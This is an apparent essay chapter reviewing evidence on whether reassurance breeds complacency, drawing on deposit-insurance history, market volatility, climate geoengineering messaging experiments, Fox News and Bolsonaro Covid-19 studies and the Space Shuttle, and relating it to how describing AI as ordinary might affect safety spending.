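In *Stealing Deposits* (2019), Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski studied eight American states that set up deposit insurance in the early twentieth century, before the federal government did so in 1933. The state schemes did not cover federally chartered banks, so insured and uninsured banks competed for the same customers in the same local economy. Depositors withdrew money from uninsured banks that looked weak but were far less particular about insured ones. When world crop prices rose during the First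 World War, the insured banks took greater risks and drew deposits away from their uninsured competitors. When prices fell after the war, the insured systems collapsed, with especially heavy losses.

Here the protection seems to have done more harm than good to the system it covered. The comparison between neighbouring banks is stronger than a comparison between states would be. These banks were small, depended on farming and had rather weak supervision, so other schemes need not end this way.

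Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* Countries with explicit deposit insurance tended to be more prone to banking crises, especially when the cover was generous. The effect was stronger where the law and other institutions were weak, and where governments had freed banks to set their own interest rates. They inferred that good regulation and supervision can limit the recklessness that insurance encourages. This fits Hedlund's last condition, because a bank that must hold enough capital and satisfy an inspector is less free to gamble, however little its depositors care.

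Comparing countries has the same problem as the first belt studies, since a government may insure deposits because its banks are already fragile. But that is a weaker explanation for the difference that good institutions make, which also matches what happened in the American states. Governments concluded that they should keep the insurance and supervise the banks.

### Calm markets

Insured banks and belted drivers had real protection. In *Learning from History* (2018), Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer studied how investors and banks behave after a long period in which nothing goes wrong, which is closer to the case of reassurance. They collected share prices for 60 countries, some going back 211 years, and measured volatility, or how much prices swing. They compared each period's volatility with the country's slow-moving trend, so "low" meant calm for that country and time.

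Danielsson and colleagues found that long stretches of unusually low market volatility predicted banking crises, though the level of volatility by itself did not. During those stretches, lending grew too fast and banks took on more debt relative to their capital, which left them exposed when conditions changed. The researchers regard their results as support for the economist Hyman Minsky's argument, made decades earlier, that stability is destabilising.

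People can become complacent in this way without feeling relaxed. Suppose a trading desk's rules allow it to lose no more than $10m on a bad day. If a bad day means a 2% fall in prices, the desk can hold $500m of shares. After some quiet years, the risk department estimates that a bad day means a 1% fall, so the same rule lets the desk hold $1bn. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the department has mistaken a calm record for proof that the danger is small, and a 2% fall would now cost the desk $20m.

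Unlike a deposit-insurance law, low volatility did not give investors a new guarantee. But many of them already had one, because governments often rescue large banks, and a long calm may simply have given banks more opportunity to exploit that guarantee. People also concluded that the market was safe from prices, without anyone having to tell them, and they probably trusted prices more than they would have trusted a speech. A link between calm and later crises, even one that holds over two centuries, could partly reflect booms that both quieten markets and encourage lending.

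### From a protection to a description

These findings are a guide to how large an effect to look for when someone describes AI as manageable. Road users respond to added safety by taking more risk, but this rarely cancels the whole benefit, and the best seat belt studies can hardly detect a response. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023), a study of distance between people during the pandemic, likewise found that compensation was "at best partial". Anyone who claims that reassurance about AI would cancel the benefit of safeguards altogether is claiming a larger effect than most road researchers have found.

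The evidence from banks is a reason not to rely too heavily on that. An organisation that keeps its gains and can pass on its losses responds more strongly to protection than a motorist who would be hurt in a crash. Nobody can compare the two offsets directly, because the seat belt studies measure deaths and the deposit insurance studies measure bank failures. But cases where protection does more harm than good are easier to find among banks than among motorists, for the reason theory would predict. An AI developer that would not have to pay for injuring strangers resembles a bank in this respect.

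Like the families behind the flood wall, nearly all these people relaxed because of a real protection. A driver who loses a quarter of a seat belt's benefit by driving faster is still safer than without the belt. A reassuring framing provides no such benefit, so even a slight loss of caution leaves people worse off, unless they were too cautious to begin with or the framing also led them to better safeguards. Vrolix describes a model by the psychologist Klebelsberg in which traffic becomes more dangerous whenever people's sense of safety grows more than their actual safety does.

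However, a description probably affects behavior less than a device does. A driver feels good brakes many times a day, while a minister may hear once, in a briefing, that AI is ordinary, and hear the opposite the following week. In a Canadian experiment by Grant and Smiley (1993), which Vrolix reports, drivers who had been shown how much control anti-lock brakes gave them drove faster and accelerated harder than drivers who had not. But the demonstration used a real car, which is more persuasive than a description.

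Elvik's point about prior caution suggests that a reassuring framing would matter most for companies that test their models out of fear rather than legal duty. If their directors stop being frightened, they may stop testing, whereas a company that tests because a statute requires it will continue whatever it believes about the danger, as long as someone enforces the statute. Garza and colleagues' delivery drivers complicate this a little, because the care they had chosen for themselves spread to other habits. But they had chosen a target, and there is no sign that anyone had told them the roads were safe.

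## Climate messages about progress and technical backstops

Climate researchers have tested whether words alone can weaken support for prevention. In most of their experiments, volunteers receive no protection. They read a few paragraphs about progress against climate change, or about a remedy that might exist one day, and the researchers then test whether this makes them less willing to support or pay for mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions).

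The technical backstops are forms of geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Solar geoengineering would reflect some sunlight back into space, usually by spraying particles high into the atmosphere. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, compare it to the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, after which global temperatures fell by about half a degree Celsius. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, with machines or by planting trees. Even if these methods worked well, the world would still have to cut emissions, and the worry is that people who hear about them will stop seeing the need for cuts.

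### When relying on a backstop is a mistake

Researchers usually call this effect moral hazard. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, an essay on climate economist Gernot Wagner's website, rejects that name in favor of "crowding out", because talk of the backstop displaces mitigation. A reader who relaxes after an article about carbon removal may simply be complacent, without passing any loss to someone else.

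Relying on a backstop can be reasonable. The planner in the first section's model, who knew the danger was 10%, spent $7.8bn on safeguards. If a real backstop halved the danger, that planner could spend $1.4bn less and still face a remaining danger of 0.2%. If the planner wrongly believed the backstop existed, the same saving would leave a danger of 0.4%. So crowding out does harm when people expect more from the backstop than it will deliver.

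### News of progress

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in forty years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news like this motivates people. They gave 431 participants an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about the world's progress in reducing emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help with mitigation than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also did not make people feel that their efforts could succeed, which advocates of hopeful messages had expected it to do. In a separate study of 574 people, motivation correlated strongly with negative emotions and much more weakly with hope.

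This comes closer than any road or banking study to showing that a reassuring description produces complacency. However, the main difference was between good news and bad news, so the bad news may have raised motivation rather than the good news lowering it. Hornsey and Fielding also measured motivation, not spending. Readers could easily have taken the news to mean more than it did, because when emissions stop growing, the world still emits as much as the year before and carbon dioxide continues to build up.

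### Reading about carbon removal

In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)*, Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) surveyed 984 American adults online and had them read about different forms of carbon removal. Wolske, one of the researchers, describes two competing hypotheses. People might think carbon removal solves the problem and lose interest in mitigation, or they might infer that the problem must be severe if anyone is considering carbon removal. The results favoured the first. Reading about carbon removal in general, and about some specific methods, made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for mitigation policies.

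An indirect effect is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers could assign the reading at random but not how threatened each person felt afterwards. People who feel less threatened may support climate policy less for other reasons, such as their politics. A text can also lower support by one route and raise it by another, leaving total support unchanged.

The team later ran two more experiments that varied whether people also read about heat waves, flooding and rising seas. *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*, a summary from CLOSUP, a policy centre at the University of Michigan, calls the results mixed despite its reassuring headline. Dörpmund and colleagues (2025) still describe the findings on carbon removal as divided.

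### Paying for emission cuts

Most of these studies ask people for their opinions, but Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, had people make choices with real money. Each participant in their German sample received €10 and could keep it or spend any of it on carbon credits, which cost €1 each and paid for a 50-kilogram cut in carbon dioxide. Everyone had first read about climate change. One group had also read about the risks and benefits of spraying particles into the stratosphere. Another had read an equally long text with more about future warming, to check whether length alone made a difference.

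In the final sample of 658 people, those who read only the basic text bought an average of 4.00 credits, those who read about spraying bought 4.59, and those who read the longer climate text bought 4.22. These differences could be due to chance. But after adjusting for education, feelings of moral obligation and several other factors, the researchers estimated that reading about spraying added about 0.8 credits, a statistically significant effect.

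Participants answered some of the questions used in the adjustment after they had read the text, so the text may have changed their answers, and adjusting for those answers can bias the result. The unadjusted averages are safer. A rough calculation from their margins of error puts the effect between a fall of about 0.1 credits and a rise of about 1.3, so any crowding out is probably small, whether or not the rise is real.

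The researchers also looked at why participants bought extra credits. Of those who read about spraying, 42% said it made them more alarmed about climate change and only 3% said it made them less alarmed. But people who were no more alarmed bought extra credits too. The researchers suggest that participants wanted to avoid a situation where anyone would resort to spraying. Even those who considered spraying effective, and so had the most reason to relax, did not buy fewer credits.

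Merk and her colleagues excluded nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly because they took less than 12 minutes and had probably not read the text carefully. This is sensible for testing the effect of the information, but it means the results don't show what people conclude when they skim, as a busy official might.

### A vote on a carbon tax

In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on a tax starting at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide. The tax would cost the average person about $10 a month and pay for clean energy, clean air and water, and local development. Among the half of the sample who first read a summary of solar geoengineering, 68.7% supported the tax, compared with 65.5% of the others.

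This difference of 3.2 percentage points could also be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 8. Adjustments raised the estimate to 3.5 points and made it statistically significant, but they again used answers that people gave after reading. Support rose from about 80% to 86% among people with egalitarian views and hardly changed among those who favoured social hierarchy. The vote was hypothetical and the tax was low, so this was a less demanding test than the German one.

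### Larger experiments

Later studies used bigger samples and mostly found that the information changes very little. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) measured donations to climate charities, clicks on links to climate petitions, support for a carbon tax, and stated intentions to reduce emissions in a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. They found no statistically significant crowding out. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect falls within a range that researchers treat as negligible, also supported the conclusion that there was no meaningful effect. This is more informative than a failure to find a difference, which can happen merely because a sample is small.

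Merk and Wagner reached about 340,000 people on Facebook for *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* (2024). According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024), they wrote posts for the page of a large American environmental charity and counted likes and newsletter sign-ups. Posts about solar geoengineering or carbon removal mostly did no better or worse than ordinary climate posts, except when the messengers and framings were extreme. A like shows much less commitment than a donation, but the people who saw these posts had not agreed to read anything carefully, so the study usefully complements the German one.

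Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, surveyed 2,509 Americans. Participants read a text about cutting emissions, a text about solar geoengineering, both or neither, and were then asked about eight climate policies, such as a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. None of the texts significantly changed average support. The estimated effect of reading both was an increase of 0.053 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of support to about the 52nd.

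Antoan and colleagues found that the geoengineering text made readers more inclined to think that delay would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies (by 0.195 standard deviations), and less inclined to think that technology could solve the problem without large emission cuts (by 0.144). But their support for policy did not change significantly. The argument that reassurance reduces investment in safeguards assumes that people's willingness to invest depends on how much danger they see. Here people changed their minds about the danger without wanting to do noticeably more about it, and reassured people might likewise not want to do less.

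### A partial aid or a complete solution

Most of these texts gave a fairly balanced account. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of describing solar geoengineering to Americans. Antoan and colleagues report that one highly optimistic version suggested "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change. People who read it worried less and became less supportive of policies to cut emissions. A moderate version calling geoengineering a partial solution did not have this effect. A version that described it as disastrous also reduced support, because it made geoengineering seem riskier.

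These results probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies. People seem to relax only if a remedy appears both adequate and acceptable. Merk's participants read that spraying sulphur into the atmosphere would have side effects, and many found it frightening, so it gave them little reason to relax. Planting trees is less alarming, which may be why some carbon removal texts made people feel safer.

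Whether the study measured an attitude or a costly act explains less. If people hid their complacency in surveys, we would expect it to appear when they had to pay, but it appeared in neither the carbon credits nor the donations.

The audience for *AI as Normal Technology* could resemble either of Raimi's groups. People who read its policy proposals get something like the moderate text, while those who hear only that AI is easy to control get something closer to the optimistic one.

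### Expecting other people to relax

Officials who worry that the public will become complacent may hold back something useful. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) designed a game to separate the crowding out of mitigation by geoengineering from the expectation that it will happen. They describe the game in detail in a later book.

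Groups of five people recruited online faced a simulated disaster. Four were citizens, who each had 100 tokens worth one cent apiece and would lose everything unless together they paid 160 tokens for mitigation. The fifth was a policymaker, who had 60 tokens at stake and could not contribute but could use geoengineering. Using it cost nothing and could not leave the group worse off, and if it worked, it would stop the disaster however much the citizens had paid.

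A computer set the chance of success at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% and revealed it only to the policymaker. The citizens knew the five possible values and learned whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, but not whether it had worked. Each then decided how much to pay.

A citizen who paid a fair share of 40 tokens would keep 60 if the group succeeded. A citizen who paid nothing, and so left the group short, would keep 100 tokens if geoengineering worked and none if it failed. The five chances of it working average 50%, so paying nothing was worth 50 tokens on average, and paying was only slightly better. Anyone who believed the chance exceeded 60% would have expected to keep more by paying nothing, so even mild overconfidence could have caused crowding out.

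Citizens paid the same on average whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. In a second experiment, Andrews and colleagues did not tell half the citizens the possible chances that geoengineering would succeed, so those citizens could imagine it was almost certain to work. Another set of groups played without hearing of geoengineering. Citizens paid about 50 tokens in every version. They paid very slightly less when the instructions mentioned geoengineering, but the researchers consider the difference too small to mean much.

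The policymakers nevertheless behaved as if citizens would relax. When geoengineering had a 90% chance of working, 99% of policymakers used it. When it had a 10% chance, only 39% did, although using it could only help. A policymaker who expects citizens to relax has good reason not to use it at those odds, because it will probably fail and the group will then need the citizens' money. Some players may also have thought a 10% chance was hardly worth taking, so fear of complacency may not explain every refusal.

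The refusals probably did little harm when geoengineering was least likely to work. If one group in five would otherwise have fallen short, a 10% chance of success would have saved one group in fifty. But players gave up this benefit to prevent a reaction that did not occur. Officials could make the same mistake if they exaggerate a danger, or refuse to fund a useful safeguard, because they expect the public to grow careless. An AI regulator could do so by hiding good news about a new safeguard from companies, some of which might otherwise have adopted it.

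The game does not rule out complacency. Its players stood to lose about a dollar and knew the rules, and nobody tried to persuade them that the disaster was unlikely. Members of the public also played the policymakers, so the experiment can't show how often real officials think this way.

### Less danger or better safeguards

Two reassuring messages can affect spending differently in the model. "The danger is small" lowers q, the believed probability of disaster, and so tends to reduce spending. "We can deal with the danger" raises k, the believed power of safeguards, which can increase or reduce spending.

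A message meant to raise only k may also change what readers believe about q. Hornsey and Fielding's good news might have affected both, but it lowered the sense of danger without raising the sense that action works. Feldman and Hart (2015) separated the two more carefully in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*. They compared an account of climate damage alone with messages about the efficacy of political action, for instance that politicians respond to citizens or that the policies would work, and traced how these messages affected political participation through hope, fear and anger.

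Antoan and colleagues found that people who read about both solar geoengineering and emission cuts became more confident that cutting emissions now could limit warming, while those who read about geoengineering alone became, if anything, less confident. This suggests that an honest account of a backstop is safer when it is accompanied by an account of what ordinary measures can do.

Alarm can lower k while it raises the sense of danger. In another game that Andrews and colleagues describe, groups of four students were told how much a disaster would cost them, but not how much they would have to pay to prevent it. The researchers explained that the two amounts were unrelated, but students who faced a larger loss still guessed that prevention would cost more. Even so, they paid more than students who faced a smaller loss, and more than would have maximised their earnings.

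When a danger is larger, people may decide they can't prevent it. Andrews and colleagues cite surveys in which emphasis on climate disasters overwhelmed people so much that they no longer wanted to think about the subject. *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people with a strong need to see the world as stable and fair may respond to a frightening message by doubting the evidence for global warming.

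People also trust an alarm less when the person raising it could profit from it. In a game about flooding, only the leader knew what a levee would cost, and the leader told the citizens a figure that could be false. In some groups, the leader could keep a quarter of anything the citizens overpaid. When leaders announced the highest possible cost, 32% of citizens believed those who could not profit, compared with 20% for those who could. The share of citizens who paid enough to meet that cost fell from 61% to 51%.

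### Governments and companies

Members of the public do not set climate budgets, and Merk and her colleagues point out that their results do not apply to policymakers or interest groups. The evidence about those groups is mostly what people have said. *The Political Economy of Geoengineering as Plan B* (Gunderson, 2020) quotes Rex Tillerson, a former chief executive of Exxon Mobil and US secretary of state, who based his "plan B" on "the continued evolution of technology and engineered solutions". It also quotes Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate official, who complained that American politicians were talking about stopping emission cuts while treating geoengineering as a plan B. Pasztor thought geoengineering might buy some time but was not a solution.

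*Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* predicts that vested interests will use the backstop as another reason to do too little. This may well happen, but it would not prove that the backstop changed anyone's mind, because a company that already opposes a carbon tax will welcome any argument against it. The argument could still do harm by winning over undecided legislators or making inaction easier to defend. To find out whether it does, a researcher would need to know what the government would have done without that argument.

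Some researchers argue that the prospect of future technologies delays present emissions cuts, an effect they call mitigation deterrence. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $100, a machine promised for 2050 would remove the same tonne for $60, and a tonne left in the air does $200 of damage. A government that thinks the machine has a 90% chance of working by then expects waiting to cost $74 (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 200), so it waits. If the true chance is 40%, waiting costs $144 on average and the government should have acted. In this example, delay makes sense only if the chance is above about 71%.

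According to Andrews and colleagues, every path the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change describes for avoiding catastrophic warming requires carbon removal. A plan that assumes more removal later can allow more emissions now for the same final temperature.

Moral hazard in the strict sense makes delay more tempting, because a minister who postpones action saves the $100 now and a successor pays for the machine or the damage. Voters may encourage the delay. Andrews and colleagues report that American presidents who spend more on disaster relief are more likely to win re-election than those who focus on prevention.

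A backstop can have the opposite effect if somebody else controls it. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) had 120 students play in groups of three, each with 100 units of money per round. Players first decided how much to spend on mitigation. In some sessions, they could then also use solar geoengineering from the sixth round onwards, and the highest level any player chose applied to the whole group. Both too much and too little cooling hurt players.

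Both sets of players spent roughly 48 units each in the first five rounds. After that, players with the geoengineering option spent 41 units on mitigation, while those without it spent 33. Groups used about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them, and the researchers think that players cut emissions partly to reduce the harm another player could do with it. A country might cut emissions for the same reason if it feared a neighbour's geoengineering plans, but it would be responding to worry rather than reassurance.

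## Covid-19 described as ordinary flu

Most participants in the climate experiments read a text once. In early 2020, by contrast, some broadcasters and politicians repeatedly told audiences of millions that Covid-19 was little worse than flu, or that their opponents were exaggerating it. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, called it a "little flu". Economists then used surveys, phone records and death counts to study how those audiences behaved.

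### Two hosts on one network

*Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) compared *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity*, which Fox News broadcast one after the other. Each had about four million viewers a day, more than any other programme on American cable news. The researchers used software to compare transcripts and found that the two programmes had been unusually similar in 2019, both in their topics and in how they discussed them.

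The hosts then disagreed about the virus. Tucker Carlson spent much of his 28 January programme on it and returned to it throughout February. Sean Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against President Trump. By mid-March, after Trump had declared a national emergency, Hannity was treating it as seriously as Carlson did.

Hannity's and Carlson's viewers had similar politics, so differences in their behaviour are more likely to come from what they heard. Comparing Fox viewers with CNN viewers would have mixed up the effect of the message with the effect of the audience's politics. But Carlson was as unusual as Hannity. For much of February, news outlets across the political spectrum suggested that the United States would probably contain the virus, and so did Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's infectious disease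 institute. A gap between the two audiences could therefore come from Carlson's alarm as well as Hannity's reassurance.

A survey on 3 April suggests that both Hannity's and Carlson's programmes affected when viewers responded to the virus. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or over, all regular Fox viewers, when they had first changed their behaviour because of it. Hannity's viewers did so about four and a half days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's about three and a half days earlier. The early changes were mostly washing hands more, keeping a distance from others and avoiding large events.

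Before 1 March, 16% of the sample had changed their behaviour. Hannity's viewers were 11 percentage points less likely than other Fox viewers to have changed by then, and Carlson's were 12 points more likely. The researchers calculate that Hannity, relative to Carlson, dissuaded about 24% of the viewers he could have influenced. By 1 April, 92% of the sample had changed their behaviour, and the gap between the two audiences had shrunk from 23 points to about 7.

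### Watching Hannity by accident

The survey relies on memory, and people who disliked precautions may have chosen Hannity because he agreed with them. So the researchers turned to recorded cases and deaths in about 3,100 counties. They used the television schedule as what economists call an instrument, here a reason to watch Hannity that had nothing to do with his opinions.

Suppose that at nine in the evening, when Hannity is on, 40% of households in some towns have the television on, and only 20% in others. Suppose also that Fox attracts 15% of viewers in some towns and 5% in others. Without knowing anything about what people think of Hannity, one would expect these audiences:

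| | Fox attracts 5% | Fox attracts 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% watch television at nine | 1% | 3% |
| 40% watch television at nine | 2% | 6% |

Late viewing adds one point to Hannity's audience where Fox is unpopular and three points where it is popular, and the instrument uses only the two-point difference. If people who watch television late are less healthy, that should affect late-viewing towns whether or not Fox is popular there, and if Fox viewers distrust doctors, that should affect towns where Fox is popular whether people watch early or late. The researchers can therefore adjust for late viewing and Fox's popularity separately and still see whether the virus spread faster in towns with both.

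Bursztyn and colleagues measured viewing hours only among households not watching Fox, and Fox's popularity only during evening hours when Hannity was not on, to keep enthusiasm for him from affecting the calculation. They compared counties within the same state and adjusted for age, income, education, health, hospital capacity, population density and the 2016 vote.

This method would still give misleading results if late-viewing Fox audiences differed from other Fox audiences in some way that helped the virus spread, such as eating out more often. The researchers found no significant link between the instrument and any local characteristic they checked, though they could not rule out sizeable links with income or with the share of Black or Hispanic residents. They also tried a version based on sunset, which gave very similar results. Television audiences peak about two and a half hours after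 sunset, and on 1 February 2020 the sun set 46 minutes later in Louisville than in Philadelphia, so Louisville's peak was closer to Hannity's nine o'clock start.

### Cases and deaths

The table gives estimates from the April 2022 version of the paper, which Bursztyn and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2023. Each figure is how many more cases or deaths a county had recorded by that date if its preference for Hannity over Carlson was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between television markets. An asterisk marks an estimate not statistically significant at the 5% level.

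| Date in 2020 | Cases, simple comparison | Cases, with instrument | Deaths, simple comparison | Deaths, with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 5% | 36% | 0%* | 2%* |
| 21 March | 10% | 30% | 2% | 8% |
| 28 March | 10% | 23%* | 4% | 26% |
| 4 April | 9% | 11%* | 6%* | 38% |
| 11 April | 8%* | 10%* | 9% | 33%* |

The order of events is some of the best evidence that the broadcasts caused the difference. The hosts' coverage differed most in mid-February. The gap in viewers' precautions peaked about two weeks later, the gap in cases about two weeks after that, and the gap in deaths roughly two weeks later still. A permanent difference between the places would not produce this sequence.

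The size of the effect is much less certain. For 28 March, the instrumental-variable estimate of the increase in deaths is more than six times the estimate from the simple comparison, and its margin of error runs from about 10% to 42%. The researchers think the simple estimate is too low, partly because adding controls tends to raise it, and regard it as a plausible lower bound. A sceptic could reply that neither figure is very reliable when the two methods differ this much.

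The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. The percentages only approximate differences in counts, because the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus the count, which gives a county's first death the same weight as a rise from 9 deaths to 19. When they left out counties with zero counts, the estimates were smaller, and those for cases were no longer statistically significant. The estimates also changed between drafts. An earlier version, reported in the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, gave estimates of 21%, 33% and 28% more deaths for the last three dates.

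### Fox News and staying at home

*The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (Simonov, Sacher and colleagues, 2022) studied the whole network instead of two hosts. It used Fox's channel number as an instrument, because people flicking through channels are more likely to stop at a low number and cable companies had assigned the numbers almost at random. The researchers combined local viewing figures with movement data from about eight million mobile phones.

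Simonov and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in Fox viewing in a zip code reduced the share of people staying at home by 0.76 percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated a reduction of 1.3 points. The results for CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, were inconclusive, though watching them seemed to have a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Perhaps their viewers were already cautious, so alarming coverage changed their behavior less.

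A low channel number for Fox may have led people to watch it for years before 2020, which could have made them more partisan or more distrustful of scientists. If so, they might have ignored health advice regardless of what the hosts said about Covid-19. This is the main reason to prefer the comparison between Hannity and Carlson, whose viewers had all been watching the same network.

Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2023) also used channel numbers in *The Effect of Fox News on Health Behavior during COVID-19*, and found that people in places with more Fox viewing stayed at home less and bought fewer masks, cleaning products and hand sanitizers. They concluded from a survey that both Fox's long-standing distrust of science and particular programmes' treatment of the virus contributed. In an earlier draft of the study, Republicans who watched Hannity adopted distancing later than those who did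 not, and Republicans who watched Carlson adopted it earlier, as Bursztyn and colleagues had found.

In *The safest time to fly*, Ananyev, Poyker and Tian found no significant difference in how far people travelled before the national emergency between counties where Fox was easy to find and counties where it was not. Afterwards, a county whose Fox channel number was one standard deviation higher, making Fox harder to find, cut its travel by an extra 0.6 percentage points. Hannity had changed his message by then, so this difference may reflect older distrust or an impression that outlasted the broadcasts. The lack of an earlier difference may also be because few Americans had begun to stay at home.

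The evidence on deaths is more mixed. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, an early version of Ananyev's study linked Fox viewing to significantly higher death rates. Ash's also found higher death rates, but they say the result could have been due to chance.

Fox's influence was still measurable a year later. *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* estimates that one more hour of Fox a week for the average household reduced full vaccinations by 0.35 to 0.76 per 100 people per week in May and June 2021. But by then Fox was broadcasting scepticism about the vaccines, so the estimate does not show that the reassurance of February 2020 was still affecting viewers.

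### Bolsonaro's dismissals

A president has more authority than a television host, and his supporters may also follow him out of loyalty. *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2023) used election results, card payment records and location data from about 60 million phones to study what happened after President Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the risks of Covid-19 and advised Brazilians against isolating.

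Ajzenman and colleagues compared places that had supported Bolsonaro with places that had not, before and after he spoke. National news on the same day should have affected both, so a gap that opened only after his remarks probably reflected his supporters' response. They found no significant difference beforehand, but afterwards social distancing weakened in the pro-government places relative to the others, an effect they described as large. Card spending rose immediately. The results came mainly from places with more access to media, active Twitter accounts and a larger share of evangelical Christians, who were an important part of his electorate.

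This comparison has nothing like the television schedule to help rule out other causes. Residents of pro-government towns would have gone out more anyway if their towns had fewer cases that week or their mayors relaxed the rules. There was no earlier difference between the towns, so a long-standing cause is unlikely, but another cause could have begun at the same time. The spending data show an immediate response, so they are better evidence of how quickly people reacted than of how long the change lasted.

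Even if Bolsonaro caused the change, he may not have done so by making people feel safe. Some supporters may have gone out to show support for him, or because he had told them to. The phone data cannot distinguish people who thought the virus was harmless from people who thought it was dangerous but trusted the president's advice about the economy.

### From hand washing to safety budgets

These studies show more clearly than the climate experiments that words alone can lead people to take fewer precautions. Nobody gave Fox viewers a vaccine or an insurance policy, so they were not compensating for a real protection. Most of them also knew little about the virus in February, which Bursztyn and colleagues think made them easier to persuade. Many officials know little about AI, so a confident description from someone they trust could influence them too.

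However, the viewers were deciding about personal habits that were easy to change. A person can start washing her hands more the same evening, without asking anyone. A government that wants to inspect AI systems has to pass a law, find the money and hire staff, and a company has to agree a budget. Many people take part in such decisions, so a single reassuring description is less likely to change all their minds within days. But if it did lead them to cancel an inspectorate, restoring it would take longer than a few days.

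Americans also soon saw evidence that the reassurance was wrong. Within weeks, hospitals were filling up, Hannity had changed his tone, and nearly all the viewers in the survey were taking precautions. The harms that AI safeguards are meant to prevent may be much rarer. If a disaster has a 3% chance of happening each year but an official believes the chance is 1%, there is about a 74% chance that no disaster will happen in ten years, and the official may take this as confirmation of the 1% estimate.

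A short delay did so much damage in 2020 because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, people who act eight days late face more than six times as many infections as they would have at the start. An eight-day delay to an AI safety budget will rarely matter. If the AI Futures Project is right about self-improvement, a year's delay could do as much damage as a week's delay did in the pandemic. On Narayanan and Kapoor's slower timetable, people would usually have time to notice the mistake.

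### Reassurance that asks for precautions

Bolsonaro told people that the danger was small and that they should not isolate themselves. Hannity also said the danger was small, and he said people who warned of it had political motives, which gave viewers a reason to distrust later warnings too. Narayanan and Kapoor also think some people exaggerate the danger from AI, but they ask governments to spend money on safeguards. Readers who follow all their advice will do more to guard against the danger than people who ignore the subject, whereas people who followed Bolsonaro's advice would do less.

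The Covid-19 studies therefore can't show what happens when someone calls a danger manageable and also asks for the work needed to manage it. Fauci's view in February, that the country would probably contain the virus, was closer to such a message, because containing a virus requires people to test, trace and isolate. But none of these researchers measured that message's effect on its own, which would require comparing "this is like flu, so take the usual precautions" with "this is like flu, so carry on as normal".

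The difference matters only if listeners hear both the reassurance and the request. In another part of their study, Bursztyn and colleagues offered regular viewers of Fox News and MSNBC a gift card for correctly guessing a past economic or Covid-19 statistic. Before guessing, each viewer could choose a clip from a news programme or an opinion programme. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers chose opinion, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 did not significantly change their choices. Both networks had argued in court that viewers should not take their opinion hosts literally.

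Officials reading a briefing on AI may be more careful, but they too may get the opinion without the qualifications. Comparing Covid-19 with flu did not have to discourage precautions, because health services vaccinate people against flu every year. Likewise, fuses, wiring codes and inspectors helped make electricity safe enough to have at home, but a minister who hears that AI is like electricity may not think of these safeguards.

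## The Space Shuttle after it was declared operational

The Space Shuttle was a reusable winged spacecraft that carried astronauts and cargo into orbit. On 4 July 1982, the shuttle Columbia landed in California at the end of the programme's fourth flight. President Reagan announced that from the next flight onwards, Columbia and its sister ships would be "fully operational", with "economical and routine access to space". The announcement did not make the vehicle any safer. Unlike Fox viewers, who mostly decided how to protect themselves, the American government's audience when it began to call the Shuttle routine included the people who set the programme's budget, wrote its safety rules and decided how often it flew.

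### Why NASA wanted the word

NASA had promised routine flights long before it built the Shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the second of the Shuttle's two fatal accidents, NASA won over a sceptical White House by arguing that one reusable craft could launch all of America's satellites cheaply. On paper, this required 50 flights a year. President Nixon said in 1972 that the Shuttle would revolutionise transport into near space "by routinizing it".

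The Shuttle was declared operational after only four flights, and the board gives two reasons. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle was still considered developmental. Europe's Ariane rocket had also begun to compete for commercial satellites. To attract customers, NASA charged $42m for a launch that cost it more than three times as much.

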